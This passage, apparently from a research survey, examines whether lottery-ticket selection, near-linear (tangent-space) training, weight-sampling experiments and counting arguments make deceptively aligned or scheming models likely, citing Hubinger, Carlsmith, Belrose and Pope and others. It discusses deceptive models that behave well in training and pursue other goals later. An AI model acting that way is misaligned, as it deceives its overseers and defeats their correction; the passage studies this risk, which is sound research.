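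A surviving circle is also only one component of the circuit that does the task. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle from a trained network, it could not do the task. With two circles the error was still considerable, and with three it was near zero. The random embedding supplied the circles, but training had to select a set that worked together and build the layers that add the angles.

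He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain mathematically how a frequency wins. They studied a network with 512 hidden units and 23 numbers, which allows 11 frequencies. Any list of 23 weights is a sum of waves, so each untrained unit contains all 11. For each frequency, let φ be the phase (the horizontal shift) of the wave in the unit's incoming weights, and ψ the phase of the wave in its outgoing weights. The misalignment is

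D = 2φ − ψ.

Training moves D toward zero, and the wave grows at a rate that depends on cos(D). A wave that starts large and well aligned outgrows the others, until each unit has one dominant frequency. The competition is between waves inside each unit, rather than between units as in Pinson's work. The proof assumes very small starting weights and units that square their input.

Even after training, the individual units don't add correctly on their own. Each gives a noisy output, and the noise cancels only because the units' phases are spread evenly. Even then, the combined output for 3 + 5 has false peaks at 6 and 10 (twice each number), about half as high as the true peak at 8. Waves of every frequency were present at initialization, as they are in any random list of numbers, but training produced the alignment within units and the arrangement across them.

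The training method also affects the circuits that form. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that changing the rule for updating the weights produced networks that relied on more frequencies for the same task.

These are the clearest cases in which random starting weights influence what a network learns, so they are the best support for the selection reading. But the competing frequencies are versions of one algorithm, and a network that has learned the task gives the same answers whichever ones it uses. Demski's argument is about candidates that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. In modular addition, these candidates are the memorized solution and the circuit that adds. Weight decay and the amount of training data determined which of the two the network ended up using, and no experiment here found that lucky starting weights did.

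### Random transformers with trained embeddings

*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) provides the best evidence that whole algorithms exist at initialization. Zhong and Andreas froze all the inner layers of two-layer transformers at their random values and trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens and their positions into lists of numbers, and the unembedding, which turns the network's final list into a prediction. The table gives the typical accuracy on new examples, and width is the length of the lists.

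| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% |
| Finding the value paired with a marker | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100% | 87.3% | 100% |

On the marker task, the frozen heads showed attention patterns like those of an induction circuit. Random attention layers can evidently do this kind of search if their inputs are in the right form.

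Finding the right form is a kind of training, as choosing a mask is. The modular addition task used 199 numbers, so the token embeddings and the unembedding alone hold about 400,000 trained values. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the unembedding, accuracy on new sums was 0.4%, about chance, so the random layers did not already add numbers in a way that the unembedding could decode. The parentheses result is more impressive because the task has only four tokens, and about 8,000 trained values were enough for perfect accuracy.

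This result bears more directly on ordinary training than results from masking do, because ordinary training also adjusts embeddings. SGD could in principle steer inputs toward a computation that the random layers already perform. But Zhong and Andreas found that computation in a small number of directions, each spread over many units, so it is not a lottery ticket in the original sense. In the embeddings for modular addition, the top ten directions accounted for 72.9% of the variation, and the ten most active units for only 2.8%.

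The method also worked much less well on larger problems. On a collection of simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 reached an error of 2.64, about the same as a fully trained one of width 32, while the best fully trained models reached 1.35. Zhong and Andreas also tested how well random transformers could imitate other small random transformers. The error rose sharply as the target's width grew from 12 to 32, which suggests that random layers can supply only computations that need few dimensions. They leave open whether full training develops these mechanisms or uses entirely different ones.

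### Induction circuits in language models

In a transformer with several layers, more than one pair of heads could become the induction circuit. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studies a network with three layers and one head in each, which allows three such pairs. Like the frequencies, all three do the same job, and training produces one of them or a combination. Making some of the starting weights larger tended to favour the circuit in the second and third layers, but size alone did not reliably predict which circuit would form.

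In full language models, the training data largely determines whether induction heads form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the decisive properties are how often pairs of neighbouring tokens recur and how reliably the first token of a pair predicts the second. A simple equation using only batch size and the length of the text passages predicts when the heads appear, regardless of model size. If a lucky start controlled the timing, larger models should form induction heads earlier, because they have more heads and so more chances of such a start, but they did not. Luck may still affect which heads take part.

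*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads in the Pythia family of language models to the training examples that promote them. In a model with 160 million weights, interventions on those examples weakened some heads while others became stronger, apparently in compensation. No single set of starting weights therefore seems necessary for the ability these heads provide.

Heads can also change function during training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracked individual heads through training, including function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt demonstrates. Many of these first behaved like induction heads, then gradually lost that behaviour as they became function-vector heads. The study found no heads that changed in the other direction. This looks more like evolution, in which a part that serves one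 purpose is adapted for another, than like the selection of a ready-made circuit.

Nanda and colleagues had ruled out evolution as a full explanation only for random tokens. In ordinary text, the previous token helps predict the next one, so a previous-token head could be useful before any induction head exists. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of small language models whose results are consistent with this. The models first learned which token tends to follow which, then longer fixed sequences, and only later induction and the matching of nested parentheses.

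Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that models are "initially unorganised" and get their internal structure from patterns in the training data. The studies of language models mostly support this view, whose emphasis is the opposite of the selection reading's. But it does not guarantee safety, because data can build dangerous circuits as well as harmless ones. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also stress that networks that perform equally well in training can behave differently in new situations.

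### From simple circuits to strategic deception

None of these experiments involved deception, so any conclusions about it are extrapolated from much simpler tasks. The untrained networks contained generic material such as diffuse attention, waves of every frequency and computations that need few dimensions. Training would have to supply at least the knowledge of the training process that deceptive alignment requires, and probably most of its other requirements.

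A deceptive planner's need for many parts gives only limited protection against one forming, because most of those parts, such as the ability to predict what a person wants to hear, would also be useful to an honest planner. In Nanda's random-token task, by contrast, neither head was of any use alone. Training could build each part of the planner because it is useful on its own, as seems to happen with previous-token heads, and a deceptive circuit could then arise from connections between the parts. Modular addition offers no evidence on whether training would favour those connections.

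If training did favour deceptive circuits, the change could be quick. Nanda raised the possibility that a model might go from not trying to deceive to being extremely good at it, with little warning. He called this highly speculative, because an ability that depends on many circuits might still develop gradually. Measures of hidden progress might give some warning, but Nanda and colleagues could define theirs only after they had reverse-engineered the finished circuit. To watch for a deceptive circuit in the same way, researchers would need to know in advance what it looks like.

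## The version in which training chooses among linear approximations

The circuits in these experiments formed because attention heads and hidden units changed what they responded to. In his post *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021), John Wentworth proposed a version of the hypothesis in which such changes hardly matter. He kept the idea that training selects something fixed at initialization, but his tickets are functions that approximate the whole network near its starting weights, rather than subnetworks.

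### Functions instead of detectors

Wentworth first rejected the idea that a random network already contains a dog detector that training can pick out. He argued that this would require some neuron to respond to dogs before training, which is unlikely because there are far more possible functions than neurons. Ten yes-or-no inputs alone allow 2^1,024 yes-or-no functions, while a trillion neurons is only about 2^40. Dog detectors are more special than arbitrary functions, but he doubted that they are special enough to close that gap. He accepted that very small circuits, such as edge detectors, might be present from the start.

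A commenter asked why the detector had to be a single neuron. If some weighted sum of neurons responded to dogs, gradient descent could find that sum easily. Wentworth agreed that requiring a single neuron was too strict, and suggested using the tangent space as the criterion instead.

Let f(x, θ) be the output of a network with weights θ on input x. If training changes the initial weights θ₀ by a small amount Δθ, then

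f(x, θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · ∇f(x, θ₀).

The first term on the right is the untrained network's output. The gradient ∇f(x, θ₀) lists how fast that output rises as each weight increases, and the dot means multiplying each weight's change by its entry in the gradient and adding the results. With θ₀ fixed, each choice of Δθ makes the right-hand side a function of x. The set of these functions is the tangent space at initialization, and a comment below *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* defines a ticket as any one of them.

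A network with two weights in sequence, f = abx, shows what the approximation leaves out. If a starts at 1 and b at 2, the exact output after a change is

(1 + Δa)(2 + Δb)x = 2x + 2xΔa + xΔb + ΔaΔb·x.

The linear approximation drops the last term. When both changes are 0.01, that term is 0.0001x, but when both are 1, it is x, half the original output. The tangent space includes functions for very large values of Δθ, just as a tangent line extends far beyond the region where it is close to the curve. Those functions don't resemble what the network would compute with the same weights.

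### Why very wide networks stay close to their starting weights

Wentworth thought the linear approximation was good because the weights of large networks change very little during training. Suppose a network's output is the sum of contributions from N hidden units, each multiplied by 1/√N. If every unit's weights move by about 1/√N in a helpful direction, each contribution changes by about 1/N, and the output changes by about 1. The linear approximation's error is only about 1/√N. With 10,000 units, a weight change of 0.01 per unit moves the output by about 1, with an error of about 0.01.

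The mathematics behind this was three years old. As Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, recount, Jacot and colleagues had shown that an infinitely wide network follows a linear equation throughout training. The central quantity is the neural tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x, θ₀) · ∇f(x′, θ₀),

which measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x. In a network of finite width the kernel changes as the weights do. In the infinite limit it stays constant, so the network learns by comparing inputs with a fixed measure of similarity. Researchers call this the lazy regime. Its opposite is feature learning, in which hidden units come to represent things that matter for the task, such as curves or cats.

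The proofs look circular at first. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes them as a bootstrap: they assume that the kernel is stable, show that the weights then move only a little, and use that small movement, together with the width, to justify the assumption.

### Why Demski found this version more worrying

Demski thought the brainwashing objection, that only training on T′ makes a ticket treacherous, fitted Wentworth's version less well than the original, because a ticket in Wentworth's version is a function in the tangent space and is already complete. Training changes which of the available functions the network computes, but not which functions are available.

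Demski's third premise also becomes easy to satisfy. Each training example gives one equation that Δθ must satisfy. If the network has more weights than there are examples in T and T′ together, and the gradients for those examples are linearly independent, some Δθ satisfies all the equations. The corresponding function answers correctly on T and malignly on the extra examples in T′, and it is in the tangent space before training on T begins. As with masks, the same reasoning shows that the tangent space also contains a function for every other set of answers to the extra examples.

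Many functions in the tangent space fit the training data perfectly. Wentworth wrote that SGD "effectively picks one of them at random", citing work by Mingard and colleagues, and this claim made the picture alarming. Kokotajlo's summary of the worry restates this as an equal chance for every ticket that scores perfectly.

### Which perfect fit gradient descent reaches

For the linearized network, a standard result in linear algebra identifies the choice. Let gᵢ be the gradient ∇f(xᵢ, θ₀) for training example i, and yᵢ the correct answer. The squared loss is

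L(Δθ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ, θ₀) + gᵢ · Δθ − yᵢ)².

The gradient of the loss with respect to Δθ is Σᵢ rᵢgᵢ, where rᵢ is the current error on example i, the expression inside the brackets. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds a weighted sum of the gᵢ to Δθ. Since Δθ starts at zero, it is always a weighted sum of the gᵢ.

Suppose training converges to a perfect fit, Δθ*. Any other perfect fit has the form Δθ* + v. Both give the same outputs on the training examples, so gᵢ · v = 0 for every i. This makes v perpendicular to all the gᵢ, and therefore to Δθ*, which is a sum of them. By Pythagoras' theorem,

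|Δθ* + v|² = |Δθ*|² + |v|².

Gradient descent reaches the perfect fit nearest the starting weights, so the starting weights and the data determine the endpoint. SGD reaches the same endpoint if it converges to a perfect fit, because each batch's update is also a combination of the gᵢ. Methods that rescale the step for each weight separately, such as Adam, can end somewhere else. Weight decay also changes the endpoint, because it pulls the weights toward zero.

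According to a comment under Wentworth's post, all of training in this model amounts to a single step of Newton's method, which is enough to solve linear equations, rather than a single step of gradient descent.

The derivation also gives a formula for the trained network's output on any input. Writing Δθ* as Σᵢ αᵢgᵢ and substituting gives

trained output on x = f(x, θ₀) + Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ).

The first term is the random network's output on x before training. Everything training adds is a weighted sum of x's similarities to the training examples.

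### A case with two weights

For example, the model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is exactly linear in its weights. Suppose the initial weights are (0.2, −0.7), and in every training example x₂ is 0 and the correct answer is x₁. A perfect fit then requires w₁ = 1, but w₂ can be anything.

The slope of the loss for w₂ is the error multiplied by x₂, which is zero, so only w₁ changes. With x₁ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, w₁ goes from 0.2 to 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.9, and approaches 1. Training ends at (1, −0.7), which is 0.8 from the start. The tidier solution (1, 0) fits the data equally well but is about 1.06 from the start.

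On the unseen input (0, 1), the trained model outputs −0.7, as it did before training. The kernel between this input and every training example is zero, so training on such examples cannot change this output. On the input (1, 1), which partly resembles the training data, the output rises from −0.5 to 0.3. The correct contribution from x₁ carries over from training, but the accidental contribution from x₂ remains.

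The randomness that Wentworth described comes from the initial weights. If the starting value of w₂ is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, its final values over repeated runs follow the same bell curve. For this model, choosing the fitting weights nearest to a random starting point is equivalent to drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit. "At random" therefore fairly describes many training runs taken together.

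This does not imply equal odds. In this example, w₂ ends between −0.5 and 0.5 in about 38% of runs, and beyond 5 in either direction in fewer than one run in a million. Suppose T′ contains examples that require w₂ = −5. The solution (1, −5) is a ticket and fits T perfectly, but gradient descent on T never reaches it from (0.2, −0.7), because the loss on T does not depend on w₂ and so w₂ stays at −0.7. Demski's fourth premise is therefore only half right.

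Behaviour on the unseen input comes from the random initial weight. Training neither removes this behaviour nor directs it toward a goal. An initial weight of 0.7 was as likely as −0.7 and would have produced the opposite response. With weight decay, the response would fade, because nothing would stop w₂ from shrinking toward zero.

### Whether real networks stay in the tangent space

A commenter under Wentworth's post suggested testing this directly by solving the linear equations for the best fit in a random network's tangent space and checking whether the result is about as good as ordinary training. One reader of the 2021 discussion reported experiments in which the gap between near-linear and ordinary networks grew with the difficulty of the task, from 0.5% on MNIST to 13% on CIFAR and 18% on a subset of ImageNet. Making the network much wider closed only part of the gap. Even on MNIST,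 the weights took a substantially different path from the one the theory predicts.

Frankle and colleagues' experiments on instability provide further evidence. In a linearized network with squared loss, the training loss on the straight line between two solutions never exceeds the higher of the losses at its ends. But when they trained copies of each network from the same random weights, the error rose sharply along the line between the trained copies in every network except the small MNIST one. The other networks must therefore have left the near-linear regime early in training.

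*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, a reply posted in the same month as Wentworth's proposal, explains that in the limit of infinite width, the hidden units go on computing exactly what they computed at random initialization. (GP stands for Gaussian process, a closely related description of infinitely wide networks.) The output can still change a lot because it is a sum over so many units that each one hardly needs to change. Any useful unit, such as a car detector, would therefore have to exist at initialization, which the post calls extremely unlikely for functions of any complexity. Wentworth had given up the idea of ready-made detectors because of the same difficulty.

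Wentworth accepted the proof but not the conclusion, because combinations of units can change noticeably even when single units don't, and researchers who interpret networks often study combinations. He added that when many solutions fit the data, the starting point influences which one training reaches, as it does in the two-weight model. The post's author replied that only a few special combinations change, which allows only the weakest kind of transfer from one task to another. Knowledge of eyes, for example, would carry over only if eyes were related to the correct output in the same way in both tasks.

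In the earlier model of a two-part circuit, the linear approximation drops the term that lets the two parts reinforce each other, so each keeps growing at its initial rate. The circuit's effect then takes about 5,000 units of time, instead of 4.6, to reach 1. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) cites several accounts of grokking that fit this contrast. They describe grokking as a delayed move from near-linear training, in which the network memorizes, to feature learning.

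Recent theory mostly treats the fixed kernel as a useful special case. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives the kernel in three lines, then objects that with the kernel frozen, nothing that happens inside the network affects its training: "This cannot be the crux of deep learning." According to *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks*, by Göring, London and colleagues, networks sometimes outperform kernel methods by orders of magnitude because they adapt their internal representations to the data. Chris Mingard, whose earlier results Wentworth relied on, co-wrote the paper. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) dissents, arguing that even lazy networks have features that evolve during training, if one looks beyond the activity of single neurons.

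The most relevant test for language models is in *Don't be lazy* (2025), where Dey, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with up to 1.9 billion weights and compared rules for scaling each layer's contribution as the network gets deeper. One rule makes the network partly lazy, because each block of layers approaches its own linear approximation as the depth L grows, with the nonlinear part shrinking in proportion to 1/√L. Under the other, every layer keeps learning features. At the best shape for the largest models, the partly lazy version reached a loss of 2.326 and the feature-learning version 2.286. With 179 layers, the losses were 2.417 and 2.330.

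Neither model was fully linear, so the comparison probably understates what a language model would lose by staying in the tangent space. Some of the difference may come from tuning, since the partly lazy rule made it harder to reuse settings chosen on shallow networks. But the image experiments found a difference in the same direction, and developers have good reason to avoid the lazy regime when they train a model from scratch. In 2023, a commenter on Arike's survey of the lottery ticket hypothesis doubted that the small-change picture applied to the latest language models.

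### Fine-tuning is closer to linear

The evidence looks different for fine-tuning, in which developers train an already capable model further on a smaller set of data. Here θ₀ is the list of pretrained weights. The model already has its useful features and needs only modest changes. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the linear approximation also holds around pretrained weights if the network is wide enough.

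Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the kernel while fine-tuning two language models with 8 billion weights each in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The kernel changed in size but kept almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity to the initial kernel above 0.99. They interpret this as the model amplifying features it already had instead of learning new ones. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports linear approximation errors between 0.0065 and 0.018 for two models of similar size on two tasks.

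*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. Reinforcement learning preserved the base model's features better, and kernel measurements on a model with 3 billion weights suggested that it was operating in the lazy regime.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tried to keep fine-tuning near-linear by penalizing distance from the pretrained weights. Their main tests used LoRA on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million weights. On a task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, a fairly strong penalty cut the distance from the pretrained weights from 2.52 to 0.34 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 91.2% compared with 91.6%. The gap between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation fell less, from 2.79 to 2.30, and weaker penalties widened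 it. This is weaker support than the paper's title suggests. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) forced vision transformers to fine-tune entirely within the tangent space, and in most cases they performed about as well as after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Treachery in a near-linear network

In the formula for the trained output, treacherous behaviour on an unseen input can come from the function the network computed before training or from the way the training answers carry over to similar inputs. When training starts from random weights, the first source is noise, and developers could remove it by subtracting the untrained network's output from the trained network's. The second source depends on the data and the kernel. It could produce harmful behaviour if the training answers themselves tended towards such behaviour, but that would be a systematic result of training on T and would not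 require a lucky ticket.

A near-linear network may be able to do more than simple things. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) studied kernel machines, whose features are fixed by construction. Each input contained seven worked examples of an unknown linear rule and one new question, and the model had to infer the rule. As the amount of training data grew, the machines first learned the average of the training rules, then something close to a general method for inferring new rules, and finally a method that relied on recognizing rules from training. So a procedure that learns from its input can arise without any circuit forming.

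This removes one reason for thinking that only feature learning could produce mesa-optimizers. But the procedure is approximately a degree-three polynomial in 47 numbers, which is much simpler than a planner that knows about its own training. Turnbull and Simon also note that feature learning makes such procedures more efficient to learn. The machines learned simple components before complex ones rather than settling on a random function among those that fit, so their behaviour on new rules was predictable from the kernel and the data.

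Part of Demski's worry still holds, because training on T can leave unchanged whatever T never tests. In a randomly initialized network, only accidental behaviors would be preserved this way, and the networks that developers care most about don't stay near their random weights anyway. But fine-tuning does seem to stay fairly close to its starting point, where f(x, θ₀) is the output of a capable model. If pretraining had given that model a harmful response to some unusual input, near-linear fine-tuning on examples with little similarity to that input would leave the response almost unchanged.

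## Whether deceptive solutions outnumber honest ones

Near-linear training ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting weights, so it is not equally likely to reach every perfect fit. Kokotajlo's version of the worry about deceptive tickets, which Flint quotes, assumes that it is equally likely to reach each one. Kokotajlo adds that deceptive agents should outnumber aligned ones among the tickets with perfect scores, and concludes that we should expect deception.

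Suppose N_D deceptive candidates and N_H honest ones fit the data, and w_D and w_H are the average chances that training ends at any one of them. The odds of deception are then

(N_D / N_H) × (w_D / w_H).

Counting gives only the ratio of deceptive to honest candidates, and in Kokotajlo's version of the argument, training is equally likely to select any candidate. If there are a million deceptive candidates for every honest one, that assumption makes deception almost certain. But if training is a billion times as likely to select each honest candidate as each deceptive one, the odds are a thousand to one in favour of honesty.

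### Four functions that fit the same data

A small example shows how much depends on the weights. A function of three switches, x, y and z, each 0 or 1, has eight possible inputs. Suppose the intended function outputs x, and the training data cover every input except the two where x and y are both 1. Each missing output can be 0 or 1, so four functions fit the data perfectly.

One way to favour simple functions is to write each one as a formula, count its variables and operations, and halve its weight for every additional symbol:

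| Function | Output when x, y, z = 1, 1, 0 | Output when x, y, z = 1, 1, 1 | Symbols | Equal weighting | Simplicity weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 84.2% |
| x and not y | 0 | 0 | 4 | 25% | 10.5% |
| x and not (y and z) | 1 | 0 | 6 | 25% | 2.6% |
| x and (z or not y) | 0 | 1 | 6 | 25% | 2.6% |

Weighting the functions by simplicity instead of equally raises the chance of selecting the intended one from one in four to more than four in five, even though the number of unintended functions stays the same.

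The simplicity weighting helps here only because the intended function happens to be the simplest. If the designers had wanted "x and not (y and z)", the same weighting would have cut that function's share from 25% to 2.6%. A preference for simplicity therefore makes deception less likely only if honest models are simpler than deceptive ones.

### Hubinger's two scenarios

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the edited transcript of a talk, Evan Hubinger argues that training can be more likely to produce one model than another even when both have equal training scores. He gives the example of a network trained to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Colour and shape predict the label equally well, but gradient descent consistently produces a network that uses colour. The outcome depends on the inductive biases of training, which make some models more likely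 than others that fit the data equally well. Hubinger thinks these biases are poorly understood, so he works through two possibilities.

In the first, path dependence is low, and similar training runs converge on essentially the same solution, whatever happened early on. In the second, path dependence is high, and runs on the same data can produce very different models, depending on what each learned first. He cited copies of the language model BERT that generalized very differently after fine-tuning on the same data as evidence for high path dependence. His evidence for low path dependence included grokking, where a network reaches the exact algorithm after a long detour. He leaned slightly toward low path dependence but considered both plausible, with a continuum between them. Grokking is better evidence for low path dependence in what a network computes than in its circuits, since networks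 that have learned modular addition give the same answers using different frequencies.

The low path-dependence scenario resembles the selection reading. In both, training selects from a fixed set of candidates by a fixed criterion, and the intermediate stages don't matter. But Hubinger's candidates are all the models that training could reach, whether or not any part of them exists in the randomly initialized network. He also expects repeated runs to agree, whereas a random draw among tickets would give a different winner each time.

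He assumes that training is demanding enough that any successful model must fully understand what its trainers want. Three kinds of model could then score perfectly. An internally aligned model has the intended goal built in. A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to whatever its trainers want, and follows it. A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal. There is essentially one way to be internally aligned and several ways to be corrigibly aligned, but a deceptively aligned model can have almost any long-term goal.

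Hubinger then turns this count into an argument about length. He treats a model as a description of the world, a planning procedure and a goal. All three kinds of model need about the same world model and planner, so they differ in how many bits it takes to specify the goal. The internally aligned model needs more bits as what the trainers want becomes more complex, while the deceptive model still needs only a few, because a simple goal such as "gold coins" is enough. As tasks become more complex, the deceptive model should eventually be the simplest.

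Hubinger described the alignment problem as some number of bits "underwater". If every extra bit halves a model's prior probability, as in Solomonoff induction, ten bits would put the odds at about a thousand to one in favour of deception. A modest change to training might overcome those odds, but ten thousand bits would probably require a fundamentally different training process. He did not know which figure was closer.

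One disadvantage of deceptive models is that they need extra steps of reasoning to work out that good behaviour serves their goal. Hubinger doubts that a preference for fast computation will prevent deception. In the double descent curves he shows, the smallest model that fits the training data has the worst error on new data, so developers have reason to avoid such a preference. He also holds that the extra reasoning adds to the model's running time but not to the length of its description.

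The argument depends heavily on that last claim. If a deceptive goal saves 30 bits, but the machinery for reasoning about training takes up 40 bits that an honest model doesn't need, then the honest model is about a thousand times as likely. Nobody has measured either number in a neural network, or shown that large networks keep their goals in a separate part whose size could be counted in bits.

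### What random sampling of weights produces

One obvious way to weight the functions a neural network can compute is by the share of all possible parameter settings that produce each one. If training respects these shares, it acts like drawing random parameter settings repeatedly and keeping the first that fits the data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) tested how closely training matches this procedure.

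In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained networks to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones using 10,000 images. They treated two networks as the same function if both gave the same answers on 100 test images, which allows 2^100, or about 10^30, different functions. They trained a million networks from different random starting weights, stopped each at its first perfect score on the training images, and counted how often each function appeared. For comparison, they estimated how often each function would appear if they drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fit the training images. Doing this directly would have taken far too long, so they based the estimate on the Gaussian-process description of infinitely wide networks.

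The two sets of probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the total probability in both. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. If all 10^30 functions had been equally likely, more than half of the runs would have made between 47 and 53 mistakes on the 100 images, and only about one run in 10^25 would have made three or fewer.

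In one sense, the experiment by Mingard and colleagues supports Wentworth's claim that SGD picks a solution at random, but it found that some solutions are far more likely than others. This contradicts Kokotajlo's version of the claim, which gives every solution an equal chance. Tangent-space training, which Wentworth took as his model, matched SGD less closely. The functions it sampled made up only 65.8% of SGD's probability.

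The experiment can't show whether SGD's bias toward some functions favours honest ones. A classifier with a hidden response to yellow squares gives the same answers on ordinary digits as one without it, so Mingard and colleagues would have counted the two as one function. They also found smaller differences that depended on the optimizer and its settings, and could not measure SGD's probability for functions with many errors, because SGD never produced them.

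*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) describes how Chiang and colleagues sampled real networks. Their method, Guess & Check, draws random weights until the training error falls below a threshold. On very simple tasks, the resulting networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues proposed that good solutions occupy more of the space of possible weights than bad ones, an idea known as the volume hypothesis. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the effect to the architecture. Its experiments reproduced the result with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions.

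Peleg and Hein later disputed the finding, attributing it to details of initialization and loss scaling, according to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026). They found that Guess & Check generalized worse than SGD, but their training sets had at most 32 examples because guessing quickly becomes impractical with more. Yang and colleagues then used a technique from molecular dynamics on larger datasets and often found that typical solutions did as well as SGD's or better.

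Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They studied networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, using a method from statistical physics that samples weight settings while avoiding accuracies it has already visited often. This let them estimate how many of the settings with perfect training scores had each level of test accuracy. The table compares the most common test accuracy among those settings with the test accuracy reached by gradient descent, for the smallest of their three networks.

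| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| FashionMNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| FashionMNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The gap generally shrank as the data grew, but in a deeper network on MNIST it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. At 600 images, gradient descent was still ahead in every case. So the share of weight settings that produce a solution explains much of whether training finds it, but gradient descent also has its own bias, which matters most when data are scarce. This complicates any forecast about deception, because deceptive and honest models differ exactly where there are no training data.

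These problems are also tiny. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that the match between random guessing and gradient descent had been checked only on small variants of MNIST. Guess & Check is infeasible even for a very small language model like Pythia 31M. Scherlis and Belrose started from that model's trained weights, moved in random directions, and measured how far they could go before its predictions changed noticeably. From these distances, they estimated that random initialization had about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in the surrounding region.

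The method tends to underestimate volume, and Scherlis and Belrose don't know by how much, so comparisons between networks are more informative than any single estimate. They compared a normal image classifier with a "poisoned" one, trained to do well on its training images but badly on certain others. By the end of training, the poisoned network occupied a smaller region. This is modest evidence that behaving well in training and badly elsewhere can reduce volume. But the poisoned network had to learn its bad behaviour case by case, while Hubinger's deceptive model gets both good and bad behaviour from one short goal. Scherlis and Belrose think their results broadly fit the volume hypothesis, but they think its strongest form, in which training draws networks exactly in proportion to their prior probability and fit, is likely false.

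### A prior over functions and a single random network

The sampling experiments concern probabilities over many initializations. If a function has a probability of 1%, about one training run in a hundred produces it. Training could build the function from scratch in each of those runs, so the probability doesn't imply that any of the networks contained a circuit for it at initialization.

The existence theorems describe a single random network, but not how often training will produce a given target. Even if no initial network contained a deceptive planner, training could still produce one most of the time if deceptive models occupied most of the weight settings that training can reach. Hubinger's argument about simplicity concerns only how often training produces such a model, so it does not depend on the lottery ticket hypothesis being true.

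### Counting arguments and overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024) make the most direct objection to counting arguments in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, where they use the same reasoning to reach a false conclusion. They point out that a network must compute a fairly specific function to handle new data well, whereas a network that only memorizes its training examples can do anything on other inputs. Many more functions memorize than generalize, so by the same logic we should expect training to produce networks that memorize.

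They apply this to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the examples. The share of these that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. The network still learned to add, and not because bad solutions are unreachable. In another experiment they cite, researchers deliberately trained networks that fit the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would give 50%. These networks were close to the solutions that SGD normally finds, one of which scored 98.5%.

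Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how you divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, the chance that a random chord is longer than the triangle's side has no definite value until someone specifies how the chord is chosen. The chance is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if you pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if you pick its midpoint at random within the circle.

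Belrose and Pope were criticizing Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, where a schemer is roughly a deceptively aligned model that wants power later. Carlsmith describes a strict counting argument that schemers can have many more goals than non-schemers, so SGD should select a schemer. He prefers a "hazy" version, which he admits is "not especially principled". It holds that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason why training would avoid them. Belrose and Pope consider this the same mistake with a vaguer list of possibilities, and they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

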